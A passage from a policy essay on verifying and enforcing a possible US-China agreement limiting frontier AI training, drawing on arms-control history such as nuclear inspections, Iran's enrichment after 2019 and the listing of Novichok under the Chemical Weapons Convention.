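false accusations: 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Only about 15% of the accusations are correct. A state that carried out 100 runs in a year, all lawful, would have a 0.6% chance of facing no accusations.

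A second, equally accurate test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Of the 59 flagged runs, it would flag about eight forbidden ones again and only two or three lawful ones. But two inspectors who misread the treaty in the same way will make the same mistakes however often they check. A perfect test would not settle a dispute over what the treaty means either. If 60 runs are forbidden on Washington's reading and only 10 of those on Beijing's, the two governments will disagree about 50 runs even if inspectors see everything.

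False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to comply if others may punish it anyway:

deterrence ≈ penalty × (chance of punishment if it cheats − chance of punishment if it complies)

With the test above, deterrence is 85% of the penalty. If vague wording raised the false-alarm rate to 40%, deterrence would fall to 50% of the penalty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, leave false alarms out of their model of arms control. They say that a modest rate would not change their results much, but that higher rates make a deal harder to sustain.

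### What inspectors learn besides compliance

States often refuse the obvious remedy, which is to let inspectors see more. Coe and Vaynman explain why with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another wants to check that it isn't. Inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating without teaching the inspecting state so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the host could keep opening up until the other side was satisfied.

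Iraq is the clearest of their cases. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it went on obstructing inspectors at presidential palaces and at the security service that protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had good reason to go there, since the same service was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

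Between the world wars, governments could limit battleships without inspections because spies and reporters could see the ships under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since governments could quickly put conscripts and airliners to military use. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, showing France how little it could rely on Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

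In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then decided that it could not accept the same access to its own factories. The two sides narrowed the inspections before signing the INF Treaty. For one Soviet missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

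Arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is substantial. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and a government that dislikes a limit for other reasons can always complain about spying. Iraq is the most convincing case on the second point, because captured recordings show Saddam and his officials privately discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

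### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The parties also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

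Suppose instruments record a number of unexplained tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors randomly choose which sites to visit. The table gives their chance of visiting at least one test site.

| Unexplained tremors | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20% | 42% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

On these numbers, three inspections with good seismology do better than seven with poor seismology, so a better way to recognise earthquakes would have helped Washington more than the four extra inspections it was arguing about.

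Daley applies the lesson to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run on listed chips that used more than a set amount of computation, and undeclared runs above that amount would be illegal. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare reports of chip use with inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

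Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem here can worsen another. Fuller records reassure the other side but may also reveal how a company trains its models. Better AI tools for analysing the records would uncover more violations, but also more secrets. If governments respond by holding records back, the remaining doubt gives opponents at home a reason to demand still more access. These problems arise even though the line is a number of operations, which is about as clear as an AI limit can be.

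### Why a vague object needs more access

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants and is hard to disguise, whereas weapons work is small, quick and easy to pass off as testing conventional explosives. Inspectors would therefore have to visit many military bases to be equally confident that a state was obeying a ban on weapons work. That ban is closer to what other states fear, but it would expose far more of the inspected state's secrets.

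AI agreements face the same choice. Inspectors checking a limit on training compute mainly need to know what the chips did, but to check a ban on research that "materially" advances AI, they need to know what people are thinking about. Scher leaves open which research an agreement would ban and lists 28 ways to check or help secure compliance, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, review of papers before publication, sting operations and lie detectors. Even these would miss a lot. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have worked out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than eight H100s, and knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

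Inspection tools that protect secrets need a precise question to answer. The sensor for the Soviet factory worked because it only had to determine whether a missile was the banned one. Scher suggests using an AI system in a similar way, to read a company's code and report only whether it contains forbidden research. But if the treaty doesn't define what is forbidden, human inspectors will have to read the code and argue about it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, therefore examines how broad goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" before it turns to ways of verifying them.

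Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Regulating the process makes an auditor's work easier, because a company either gave notice of a training run or didn't. But an auditor could confirm that the notices and logs are complete without learning whether the finished model is one that another state should fear.

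Another approach is to make prohibited systems look different from permitted ones. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposal by Vaynman and Volpe for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that distinguish military AI systems from civilian ones. Inspectors would then avoid much of the argument over classification. Distinct hardware would work better than watermarks, because a violator could leave a watermark off.

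Negotiators can also get a clear line by banning more. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have verified such a ban without inspections, but the economic damage would have been too great for any country to accept. MIRI's low ceiling on training is a milder version of the same trade-off, since it restricts many harmless models to set a limit that inspectors can measure.

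### Pricing a promise that grows

A government also has to estimate what it would give up by making the promise. For most members of the NPT this was fairly easy. Australia gave up the option of a weapon it had never built, and no Australian hospital or factory had to change anything. But a state that forgoes a technology used across its economy loses the benefits every year, and the loss grows as the technology spreads.

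Suppose that a promise costs 0.1% of national income in its first year and that the cost then grows at a steady rate *g*. Over ten years the total, as a share of one year's income at the start, is

0.1% × ((1 + g)^10 − 1) ÷ g

The total would be 1% if the cost never grew, 2.6% at 20% growth, and 11.3% at 50% growth. A negotiator who can't tell which growth rate applies will either ask for a great deal in return or refuse to sign.

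A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because states would miss the "massive benefits" of advanced AI. This argument is persuasive against giving up powerful AI in general, but less so against a fixed ceiling that lets people keep using existing models, because a state can at least estimate what it would give up under such a ceiling.

The promise may also change how strong the state is when the next negotiation comes. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models this with two states that divide territory year after year. One state demands a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The chance of winning a war depends on how much territory each side held the year before, so a concession today weakens the state that makes it tomorrow. That state accepts a demand if

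value of fighting now ≤ value of what it keeps this year + discounted value of fighting next year

To put numbers on this, let the whole territory be worth 1 a year and let each year count for 90% of the one before, so that owning everything forever is worth 10. War costs 1. The states start with half each, and each state's chance of winning equals its share. For the state facing the demand, fighting now is worth

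0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

If it gives up 1% of the territory and keeps 49%, it gets

0.49 + 0.9 × (0.49 × 10 − 1) = 4

The state is just willing to concede. The same calculation gives the same result every year, so after 50 years the state has given up everything without ever fighting. If territory affected strength differently, the concessions would stop at a stable balance.

Now suppose that the 1% includes the far bank of a river, and that holding it raises the other side's chance of winning to 80%. Conceding is then worth only

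0.49 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 − 1) = 1.39

The state would rather fight than accept. In Fearon's model, sudden jumps of this kind can lead to war when power is already out of balance, because the stronger state cannot commit to not asking for more later. Powell (2006) sees the same mechanism in the Munich crisis of 1938. Czechoslovakia gave up the border region that contained its main fortifications, and within six months Germany had occupied most of the rest of the country.

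States can sometimes avoid the problem by bargaining over the source of the shift in power, as the naval powers did with battleships, but only if they can identify that source. Fearon also assumes that both sides know exactly how territory turns into military strength. A state asked to forgo "frontier AI" doesn't know how much the term will cover in five years, or whether what it gives up would affect the balance of power.

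How much this matters depends on what an AI lead can do. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence is unlikely to provide a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against nuclear weapons, so a state that had it still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If that is right, neither the United States nor China would be giving up its survival by slowing down. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both, and Fearon's argument would support this. States without nuclear weapons lack this protection, so they would have reason to ask for more in return.

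If no one knows how much a state would lose by giving up building frontier models, it could be compensated with access to them. Unlike a fixed sum of money, that access would become more valuable as the state's loss grew. LawAI observes that one person's use of a model doesn't prevent anyone else's, and considers having the United States share its best new models with China. But a supplier can withdraw access overnight, as Washington's order to Anthropic showed in June.

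### What vague terms are good for

Precise terms can stop governments from signing. Fearon's work on enforcement shows that states have more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect a deal to last. Vague terms let them sign before they have settled their disagreements. According to Udinmwen, the November understanding on military AI came even as Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies. The two governments would probably not have agreed so quickly on a list of the decisions that need a human. But they have only postponed that argument, and may have to settle it during a crisis.

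Uncertainty can also make a state more careful. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, notes that an explicit red line makes a threat to retaliate against attacks on AI facilities more believable, but lets an opponent safely go right up to the line. A vaguer threat, he notes, might keep the opponent further away. The same could be true of a treaty limit, but the states that stay well within the limit are likely to be the law-abiding ones, and they may give up harmless research to do so.

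The best argument for a broad clause is that it covers evasions nobody thought of. Scher and colleagues pair their numerical limits with broad clauses. Using both seems sensible, with different consequences for breaching each. Exceeding a numerical limit could bring automatic penalties, while a suspected breach of the broad clause would first lead to consultations, so that no state would be punished solely because a rival read a vague word differently.

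An agreement to warn each other needs even less precision. In the example of the 1,000 training runs, 50 false accusations a year would probably wreck a treaty that punished violators, but 50 unnecessary phone calls would only be a nuisance. Officials could even make the test more sensitive, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous runs. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes roughly this kind of arrangement, with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, and a review after each incident. The proposal borrows its format from the two militaries' existing talks on safety at sea.

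Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected one would have no reason to warn its rival, and a warning alone doesn't stop anything. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants a pact with both shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and argues that it would not require trust. The warning signs could be fairly loosely defined, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree that one had appeared before anyone could apply a brake.

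## Holding the line: focal points and small steps across a limit

Even when two governments agree that one of them has crossed a limit, the other may decide not to respond. Some limits last for decades with little enforcement, while others fail even though everyone can measure them exactly. Whether a limit holds depends largely on where it lies and on what each side expects to happen after someone crosses it.

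### Why "none" is easier to keep than "some"

The usual explanation comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, starts with people who have to coordinate without talking. If two strangers must divide $100 and get nothing unless their answers match, they can succeed by both choosing 50-50. That answer is a focal point, meaning it stands out enough that each person expects the other to choose it. A focal point need not be fair or sensible.

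Schelling thinks focal points also matter when people can talk. A negotiator who has come down from 60% to 50% can stop there, but one who offers 49% looks ready to keep conceding. An army that retreats to a river can expect its enemy to believe it will fight there, because no place beyond the river is a more obvious place to stop than any other.

A limit that differs in kind from the alternatives is therefore easier to keep than one that differs only in degree. Schelling's examples are poison gas in the Second World War and nuclear weapons in Korea. The two sides could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer, but neither side could have guessed which one the other had in mind, whereas "no gas" left nothing to guess. Schelling thought the most natural limit for nuclear weapons was "no size, on any target".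 The smallest nuclear weapons are no more powerful than the largest conventional bombs, yet no state has used even a small one in war since 1945.

Fear of retaliation explains part of this. Japan did use gas in China, which could not reply in kind. But fear of a nuclear reply doesn't fully explain why the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using a nuclear weapon, since North Vietnam had none. Another reason for restraint, according to Schelling, is that once a rule breaks, the parties may not find a new one in time to stop a war from widening.

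Treaty negotiators can choose any number as a limit, and writing it down gives it some of the force of a natural boundary such as a river. Schelling found that people often accept a mediator's suggestion simply because it is the only one offered. But after the first breach, 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP is no more obvious a place to stop than 1.1 × 10^24.

### Steps too small to punish

Salami tactics means crossing a limit in steps each too small to provoke a response. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the term goes back at least to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have cut away his rivals' parties slice by slice. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling credits the invention to a child. A parent tells the child not to go in the water, so the child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water. Then the child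 stands up, wades about and goes a little deeper, and soon the parent is shouting at the child not to swim out of sight.

A government that watches another state do this will respond only if

cost of punishing < harm from this step + harm from later steps that punishment would prevent

If each step does a government 1 unit of harm and punishing the violator would do it 5, a government that considers one step at a time never responds, even though after six steps it has suffered more harm than a response would have caused. A government that expects ten more steps and thinks punishment would prevent them responds to the first. Its decision therefore depends on what it expects next, and an army that crosses a river has plainly decided to go further, while a small excess over a numerical limit might be the last.

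The violator can also call a step an accident and withdraw if anyone objects. If nobody objects, the step becomes a precedent. Schelling suggests that a state can discourage this by sometimes reacting harshly to minor violations. That would be a poor policy for AI because inspectors may wrongly flag many lawful training runs. Salami tactics can fail, as they did for the Soviet Union in Cuba in 1962. Since 1918, only a handful of states have taken a neighbour's territory in small steps during peacetime.

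More often, a state seizes something limited in a single move and hopes that the owner will not fight to get it back. Political scientists call this a fait accompli. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected data on all such land grabs since 1918. States gained territory this way far more often than by threats, and two-thirds of the grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. Altman argues that red lines are vulnerable to such moves if they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify.

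Fixing the wording deals with only some of these weaknesses. In the 2018 talk *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman calls a clear declared policy "no panacea" and often prefers tripwires. The Western garrison in West Berlin was a tripwire. It could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the Soviet Union could not have taken the city without attacking American soldiers.

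### Iran's enrichment after 2019

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to 3.67% enrichment and a 300 kg stock of enriched uranium, and both limits were precise and easy to verify. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and imposed what it called "maximum pressure", which Defense Priorities' *"Maximum pressure" harms diplomacy and increases risks of war with Iran* (2021) describes as an attempt to make Iran renegotiate. Iran stayed within the limits for more than a year after the US withdrawal. In May 2019 it gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore the economic benefits it had lost, and that summer it began to exceed the limits.

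| Date | Iran's step | Response | Share of the enrichment work towards 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Stock passes 300 kg | European governments urge Iran to reverse the step | 64%, as at the lawful 3.67% |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment reaches about 4.5% | The EU says that no remaining party sees significant non-compliance | 69% |
| 4 January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% begins | European governments protest, and the new US administration joins indirect talks in April | 90% |
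| Mid-April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% begins, days after sabotage at the Natanz plant | Talks continue | 98% |

The last column shows roughly what share of the work needed to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons, is already done at each enrichment level, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Most of the work goes into the first few percent, so even uranium at the lawful limit of 3.67% had already undergone more than half of it. There is no physical reason to stop at 3.67% in particular.

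Iran's first excess was tiny. Inspectors measured about 205 kg of uranium, not counting the fluorine in the compound, against a limit of 202.8 kg. European governments wanted to keep Iran in the agreement, but their main penalty, restoring all UN sanctions, would have ended it. Britain, France and Germany opened the formal dispute process in January 2020 but did not restore the sanctions. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy published an analysis arguing that Iran's moves were mainly political signals, since President Rouhani had not threatened to reduce inspectors' access. That was reasonable for the early steps. By December 2021, *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller 2021) put Iran's breakout time (here, the time to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb) at perhaps a month, down from about a year under the agreement.

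The American position became less exact as Iran's nuclear programme advanced. Robert Malley, the US envoy for Iran, said in late 2021 that Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". In March 2023 General Mark Milley told Congress that his concern was a "fielded nuclear weapon". Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Joint American-Israeli Redline on Iran's Nuclear Program* points out that Iran could make the material and design a weapon without crossing that line. In August 2024, five years after Iran first exceeded a limit, JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* was still discussing how Washington might set a red line and back it with a congressional authorisation to use force.

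Iran did not openly enrich uranium to 90%. In early 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran called an unintended fluctuation, but its declared production stayed at 60%. So 90% enrichment and a finished bomb may have worked as focal points where 3.67% did not. But staying below them did not protect Iran. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. UN sanctions returned that September, and Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026. Inspectors still cannot account for the uranium.

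Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" is a useful threat only if the other side believes that stopping will keep it safe. A Foreign Affairs essay defending Iran's position reports that after the American and Israeli attacks, ordinary Iranians began debating whether their country should have nuclear weapons.

The case is an imperfect test of Schelling's theory. Iran argued that the American exit entitled it to stop complying, and by late 2021 it wanted a guarantee that no future president would leave again, according to Foreign Affairs' *A Nuclear Iran Is Not Inevitable* (2021). A rounder number might have eroded too. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) argued that the debate over Iran focused too much on where to draw the line and too little on what the other side wanted, as Cold War debates had. Still, the erosion shows that inspectors' ability to measure an exact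 limit is not enough to make it hold.

### Which AI limits could be focal points

An AI limit would have to withstand the same tactics. A state's developer might first exceed the limit by 10% and call it an accident, then claim an exemption, and finally dispute the count.

Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the first run ends at 1.1 × 10^24. The state says that a hardware failure forced engineers to repeat some work. The second run takes 1.5 × 10^24, and the state says that the model is for medical research. The third takes 2.5 × 10^24, but 60% of that went on producing the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. The state argues that this is ordinary use and should not count:

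2.5 × 10^24 × 0.4 = 10^24 FLOP

On paper, the third run is exactly at the limit, though it used two and a half times as much computation. Few governments would abandon an agreement over any one of these moves. But if each tolerated run became the starting point for another 10% increase, the sixtieth step would match this year's largest runs, since 1.1^60 is about 300.

A round limit of 10^24 FLOP helps at first, because a training run of 1.1 × 10^24 is clearly over it. But people usually write these thresholds as powers of ten, so the next obvious limit is 10^25, which is already familiar from the EU's AI Act. A government that gives up on 10^24 may have to accept a limit ten times higher.

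A ban on training above today's largest run has a different appeal, because it would preserve the status quo, which Schelling notes has a strong pull, and leading developers would not have to shrink their runs. But companies keep the size of their runs secret, so a state could evade the limit by getting it raised. Its developer might claim an unpublished run 10% larger than the known record. The state could then ask to exempt a still larger run that was under way at signature, and later recount the old record to include post-training. Each successful claim would raise the limit for everybody. The NPT's 1967 cutoff did not have this problem, because a state can hardly invent a past nuclear explosion. Auditors could settle the record before signature, but the resulting number would be no more natural a focal point than 3.67%.

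"No AI that improves itself without human direction" sounds more like "no gas" because it forbids a kind of activity, but human direction comes in degrees. A company could reduce it gradually, like the child wading deeper. It might let its AI start one experiment in ten before anyone approves it, then exempt overnight safety research, and finally argue that a manager who can press a stop button is directing everything. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the AI company employees who petitioned for pacing tools in July wanted them for the point at which AI starts to advance beyond human control. Governments would find that point just as hard to identify. A speed limit has the same weakness, since any speed differs from the next only in degree.

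A stricter rule could require a named person to approve every training run before it begins. Inspectors could check the signatures, but not whether the person had understood what the AI proposed.

A total halt comes closest to Schelling's "none". A state cannot exceed a limit of zero by just 10%, and a recount helps it only if the new total is zero. Exemptions would weaken this advantage, because approving even one medical model would change "none" to "some". A literal halt to training would also forbid new spam filters and weather models, which no government would accept. If the halt covered only powerful AI, negotiators would again need to agree on a boundary. Scher and colleagues call their proposal a halt, but it allows approved training up to 10^24 FLOP.

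The 1963 test ban prohibited all nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the zero-yield standard later prohibited them everywhere. Negotiators could instead ban all training in large data centres, which could still run existing models, and leave small clusters unrestricted. Any training run inspectors found in a large data centre would be a violation, so they would not have to measure it. The rule would prevent the development of some useful medical models, reinforcement learning would still be hard to tell from ordinary use, and the definition of a "large" data centre would be arbitrary. Even so, this looks like the best focal point of the group for governments that fear training enough to accept these drawbacks.

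### Holding an arbitrary number with small penalties

Arbitrary numerical limits often work reasonably well. Most drivers stay near the speed limit because fines are easy to impose and they will be on the same road tomorrow. States that expect to benefit from an agreement for years likewise have reason not to risk it for a small gain. Small penalties also make it worthwhile for other states to respond to small breaches.

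Under the 1972 limits on American and Soviet missile launchers, the Soviet Union could add launchers on new submarines beyond a set number only if it dismantled older ones. By March 1976 it was 41 launchers behind schedule on the dismantling and admitted this in the two countries' joint commission. It agreed to finish by 1 June and, at American insistence, to begin no sea trials of further submarines carrying replacement launchers until then. It kept both promises. The numbers were not a natural focal point, but the penalty was small enough to use and directly related to the breach.

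Schelling describes similar pressure between allies. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman stopped supplying the French army until it withdrew.

An AI agreement could subtract twice any excess from the limit on the developer's next run. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a run of 1.1 × 10^24 would reduce the next limit to 0.8 × 10^24, so the two runs together would use less computation than two runs at the original limit. A second breach could delay deliveries of new chips, and a third could suspend all training at the site. If these penalties were automatic, governments would not have to decide each time whether a small excess was worth a crisis. Iran's agreement had no comparable penalty for exceeding a limit by 1%.

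Inspectors who work in the data centre every day could also act as a tripwire, because expelling them is much harder to pass off as an accident. NTI's *Eric Brewer on the Iranian Nuclear Program's Entry Into Dangerous New Territory* describes a proposal for daily visits to Iran's enrichment sites. But a state can also reduce inspectors' access in small steps. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed some of the inspectors' cameras the following year.

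Small penalties work best when a breach is easy to reverse. When the Soviet Union dismantled its old launchers three months late, the delay gave it little advantage. But a developer that exceeds a training limit keeps the weights, even if its next allowance is reduced. Penalties imposed after a breach can therefore enforce a training limit only if the limit is far enough below the dangerous level that a state can exceed it a few times without producing the model that others fear.

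## Deciding who may change the definition

As algorithms improve each year, models trained within a fixed limit get closer to the dangerous level, so somebody has to be able to move the limit. Getting all the members to agree may take years, but if a small committee decides, a state may have to obey a limit it never accepted.

### Five procedures already in use

Several existing agreements let someone change a list or a number without renegotiating the whole text. They include the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments coordinate their nuclear export controls, and the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

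| What can change | Who decides | Time needed | Does it bind a state that objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials under IAEA safeguards | The agency's 35-member Board, by simple majority | No set period | Only once the state accepts the change |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group's export lists | All 48 members, by consensus | No set period | One objection blocks the change |
| Lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention | An executive council, or all members if a state objects | About a year without an objection | Yes |
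| Montreal Protocol's limits | All parties, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | At least 14 months in 1995–96, including notice | Yes |
| Compute threshold in the EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Three to six months after the Commission acts | Yes |

Article XX of the IAEA's statute lets the Board add to the fissionable materials the agency safeguards. But under the standard safeguards agreement, an addition applies to a state only after the state accepts it. The Board has been cautious with this power. In 1999 it considered neptunium-237, a reactor by-product that could be used in a bomb, and settled for voluntary reporting.

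The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty. Each government writes the agreed lists into its own export law, so no member has to follow a rule it opposed, but any member can block a change to the lists. One full review ran from 2010 to 2013.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) makes it easier to change the limits on listed chemicals than to add a new chemical. The parties can tighten those limits through an "adjustment", which binds even those that voted against it. To add a chemical, they have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Adjustments still take months. The parties need six months' notice of a proposal, and changes they adopted in December 1995 took effect the following August, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

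The voting rule for adjustments has changed too. Originally, the two-thirds majority had to include parties accounting for at least half of total consumption, so the largest users could block a change. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, instead requires majorities of both developing countries and the other parties. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same choice. If votes depended on how many chips a country had, the United States and China could block any change, while a double majority would give countries without frontier developers a real say.

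Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP as technology develops. It first consults experts from the member states, under the Act's *Chapter XI*. The Parliament or the Council of national governments then has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. A single government cannot block the change, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object. This is the fastest of the five procedures, but EU members had already handed much of their lawmaking to shared institutions, and the threshold does not ban anything.

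### Twenty-seven months to list Novichok

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow procedure for amendments and a quicker one for technical changes. A single vote against an amendment defeats it. The quicker procedure covers the schedules, which list the chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Under *Article XV*, the executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation on a proposed change. If it recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change normally takes effect for every member 180 days after members receive notice of its approval. An objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote.

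The first major test of this procedure followed the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-developed nerve agents that the schedules did not list. The table shows how long it took to change the schedules, and how much less restrictive a fixed compute ceiling would have become in the same time if algorithms improved threefold or tenfold a year.

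| Date | Step | Loosening at threefold a year | Loosening at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | The attack in Salisbury | None | None |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose a change | 2.0-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 14 January 2019 | The executive council recommends it | 2.6-fold | 7.3-fold |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 3.3-fold | 13-fold |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of members adopts it | 6.7-fold | 54-fold |
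| 7 June 2020 | It takes effect | 12-fold | 180-fold |

The last row is simply the yearly rate raised to the power of the time in years:

3^(27 ÷ 12) ≈ 12

At that rate, by June 2020 a lawful training run of 10^24 FLOP would have produced a model that needed about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train at the time of the attack.

Some of the delay was avoidable. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, describes how several governments, including Russia's, called for a change in April 2018 without fully realising that a member had to propose it formally. The proposal came six months later. Russia then submitted its own list of additions, which the council rejected, largely because one of the five items did not qualify. Russia objected to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC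 States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its objection after the other members accepted its alternative proposal. The final 180 days were a waiting period that began when the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention, notified members on 10 December, according to its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

Even without an objection, the three periods add up to 360 days, in which a compute ceiling would loosen about threefold at the slower rate. The delay also did less harm than it would under an AI agreement, where the compute ceiling would largely determine what is lawful. The convention's general purpose criterion already banned Novichok agents as weapons, and adding them to the schedules only brought declarations and inspections.

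A list of forbidden items can also miss close variants. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was still not on the schedules, though its structure combined features of several chemicals that members had just added. MIRI's list of approved training techniques avoids this problem because it names what is allowed instead of what is forbidden.

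### The emergency power in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues propose a much faster procedure. Article III of their draft lets the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, immediately change the training thresholds, the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto.

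An emergency power to tighten the limit seems reasonable, because developers can recover from a mistake. A company that had to stop a run could save the weights and resume a month later. But the draft does not restrict the power to tightening. Suppose a country outside the agreement was catching up, and the Director-General responded by raising the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP for thirty days. A gigawatt data centre could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about ten hours, and the developer would keep the model after the old limit returned. The draft should rule this out. It should also state whether the Director-General may issue a nearly identical order on day 31, and whether a Council member can veto an order before the thirty days end.

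The vetoes create a more serious problem, because a state that wants a looser limit only has to veto each attempt to lower it. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a year of vetoes has the same effect as raising the limit tenfold. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits, but it protects only the numerical limit, not what developers can achieve within it.

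The draft also makes some kinds of loosening easier than tightening. The technical body's exemptions for medical models and other safe uses stand unless a Council member vetoes them, but an emergency reduction of the ceiling lapses unless both members approve it. The technical body can test new models to see whether the thresholds need revising, but the Council does not have to act on the results.

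### Whether a state has agreed to later changes

States outside the Council have more reason to complain. If Washington and Beijing lowered the ceiling to 10^23 FLOP, Brazil would have to comply without having had a vote. The two governments could also amend the treaty's main articles by themselves. Other parties may suggest amendments, but the Council can ignore them. To leave, a party would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Other states could still use force against it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence. A state that signed the treaty would therefore accept both the ceiling of 10^24 and whatever ceiling the two governments later replaced it with.

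An American court dealt with a similar objection in a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing it by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, including 7,659 tonnes of new production, and said governments should take existing stocks into account. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued, arguing that the EPA had to subtract the stocks, which seem to have been large enough to cover the whole allowance.

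The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) rejected the claim because the parties' decisions were not law that a federal court could enforce. If they were, the judges reasoned, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. They gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think that American law had changed. The court called the clause on critical uses an "agreement to agree", which governments could enforce only by negotiating.

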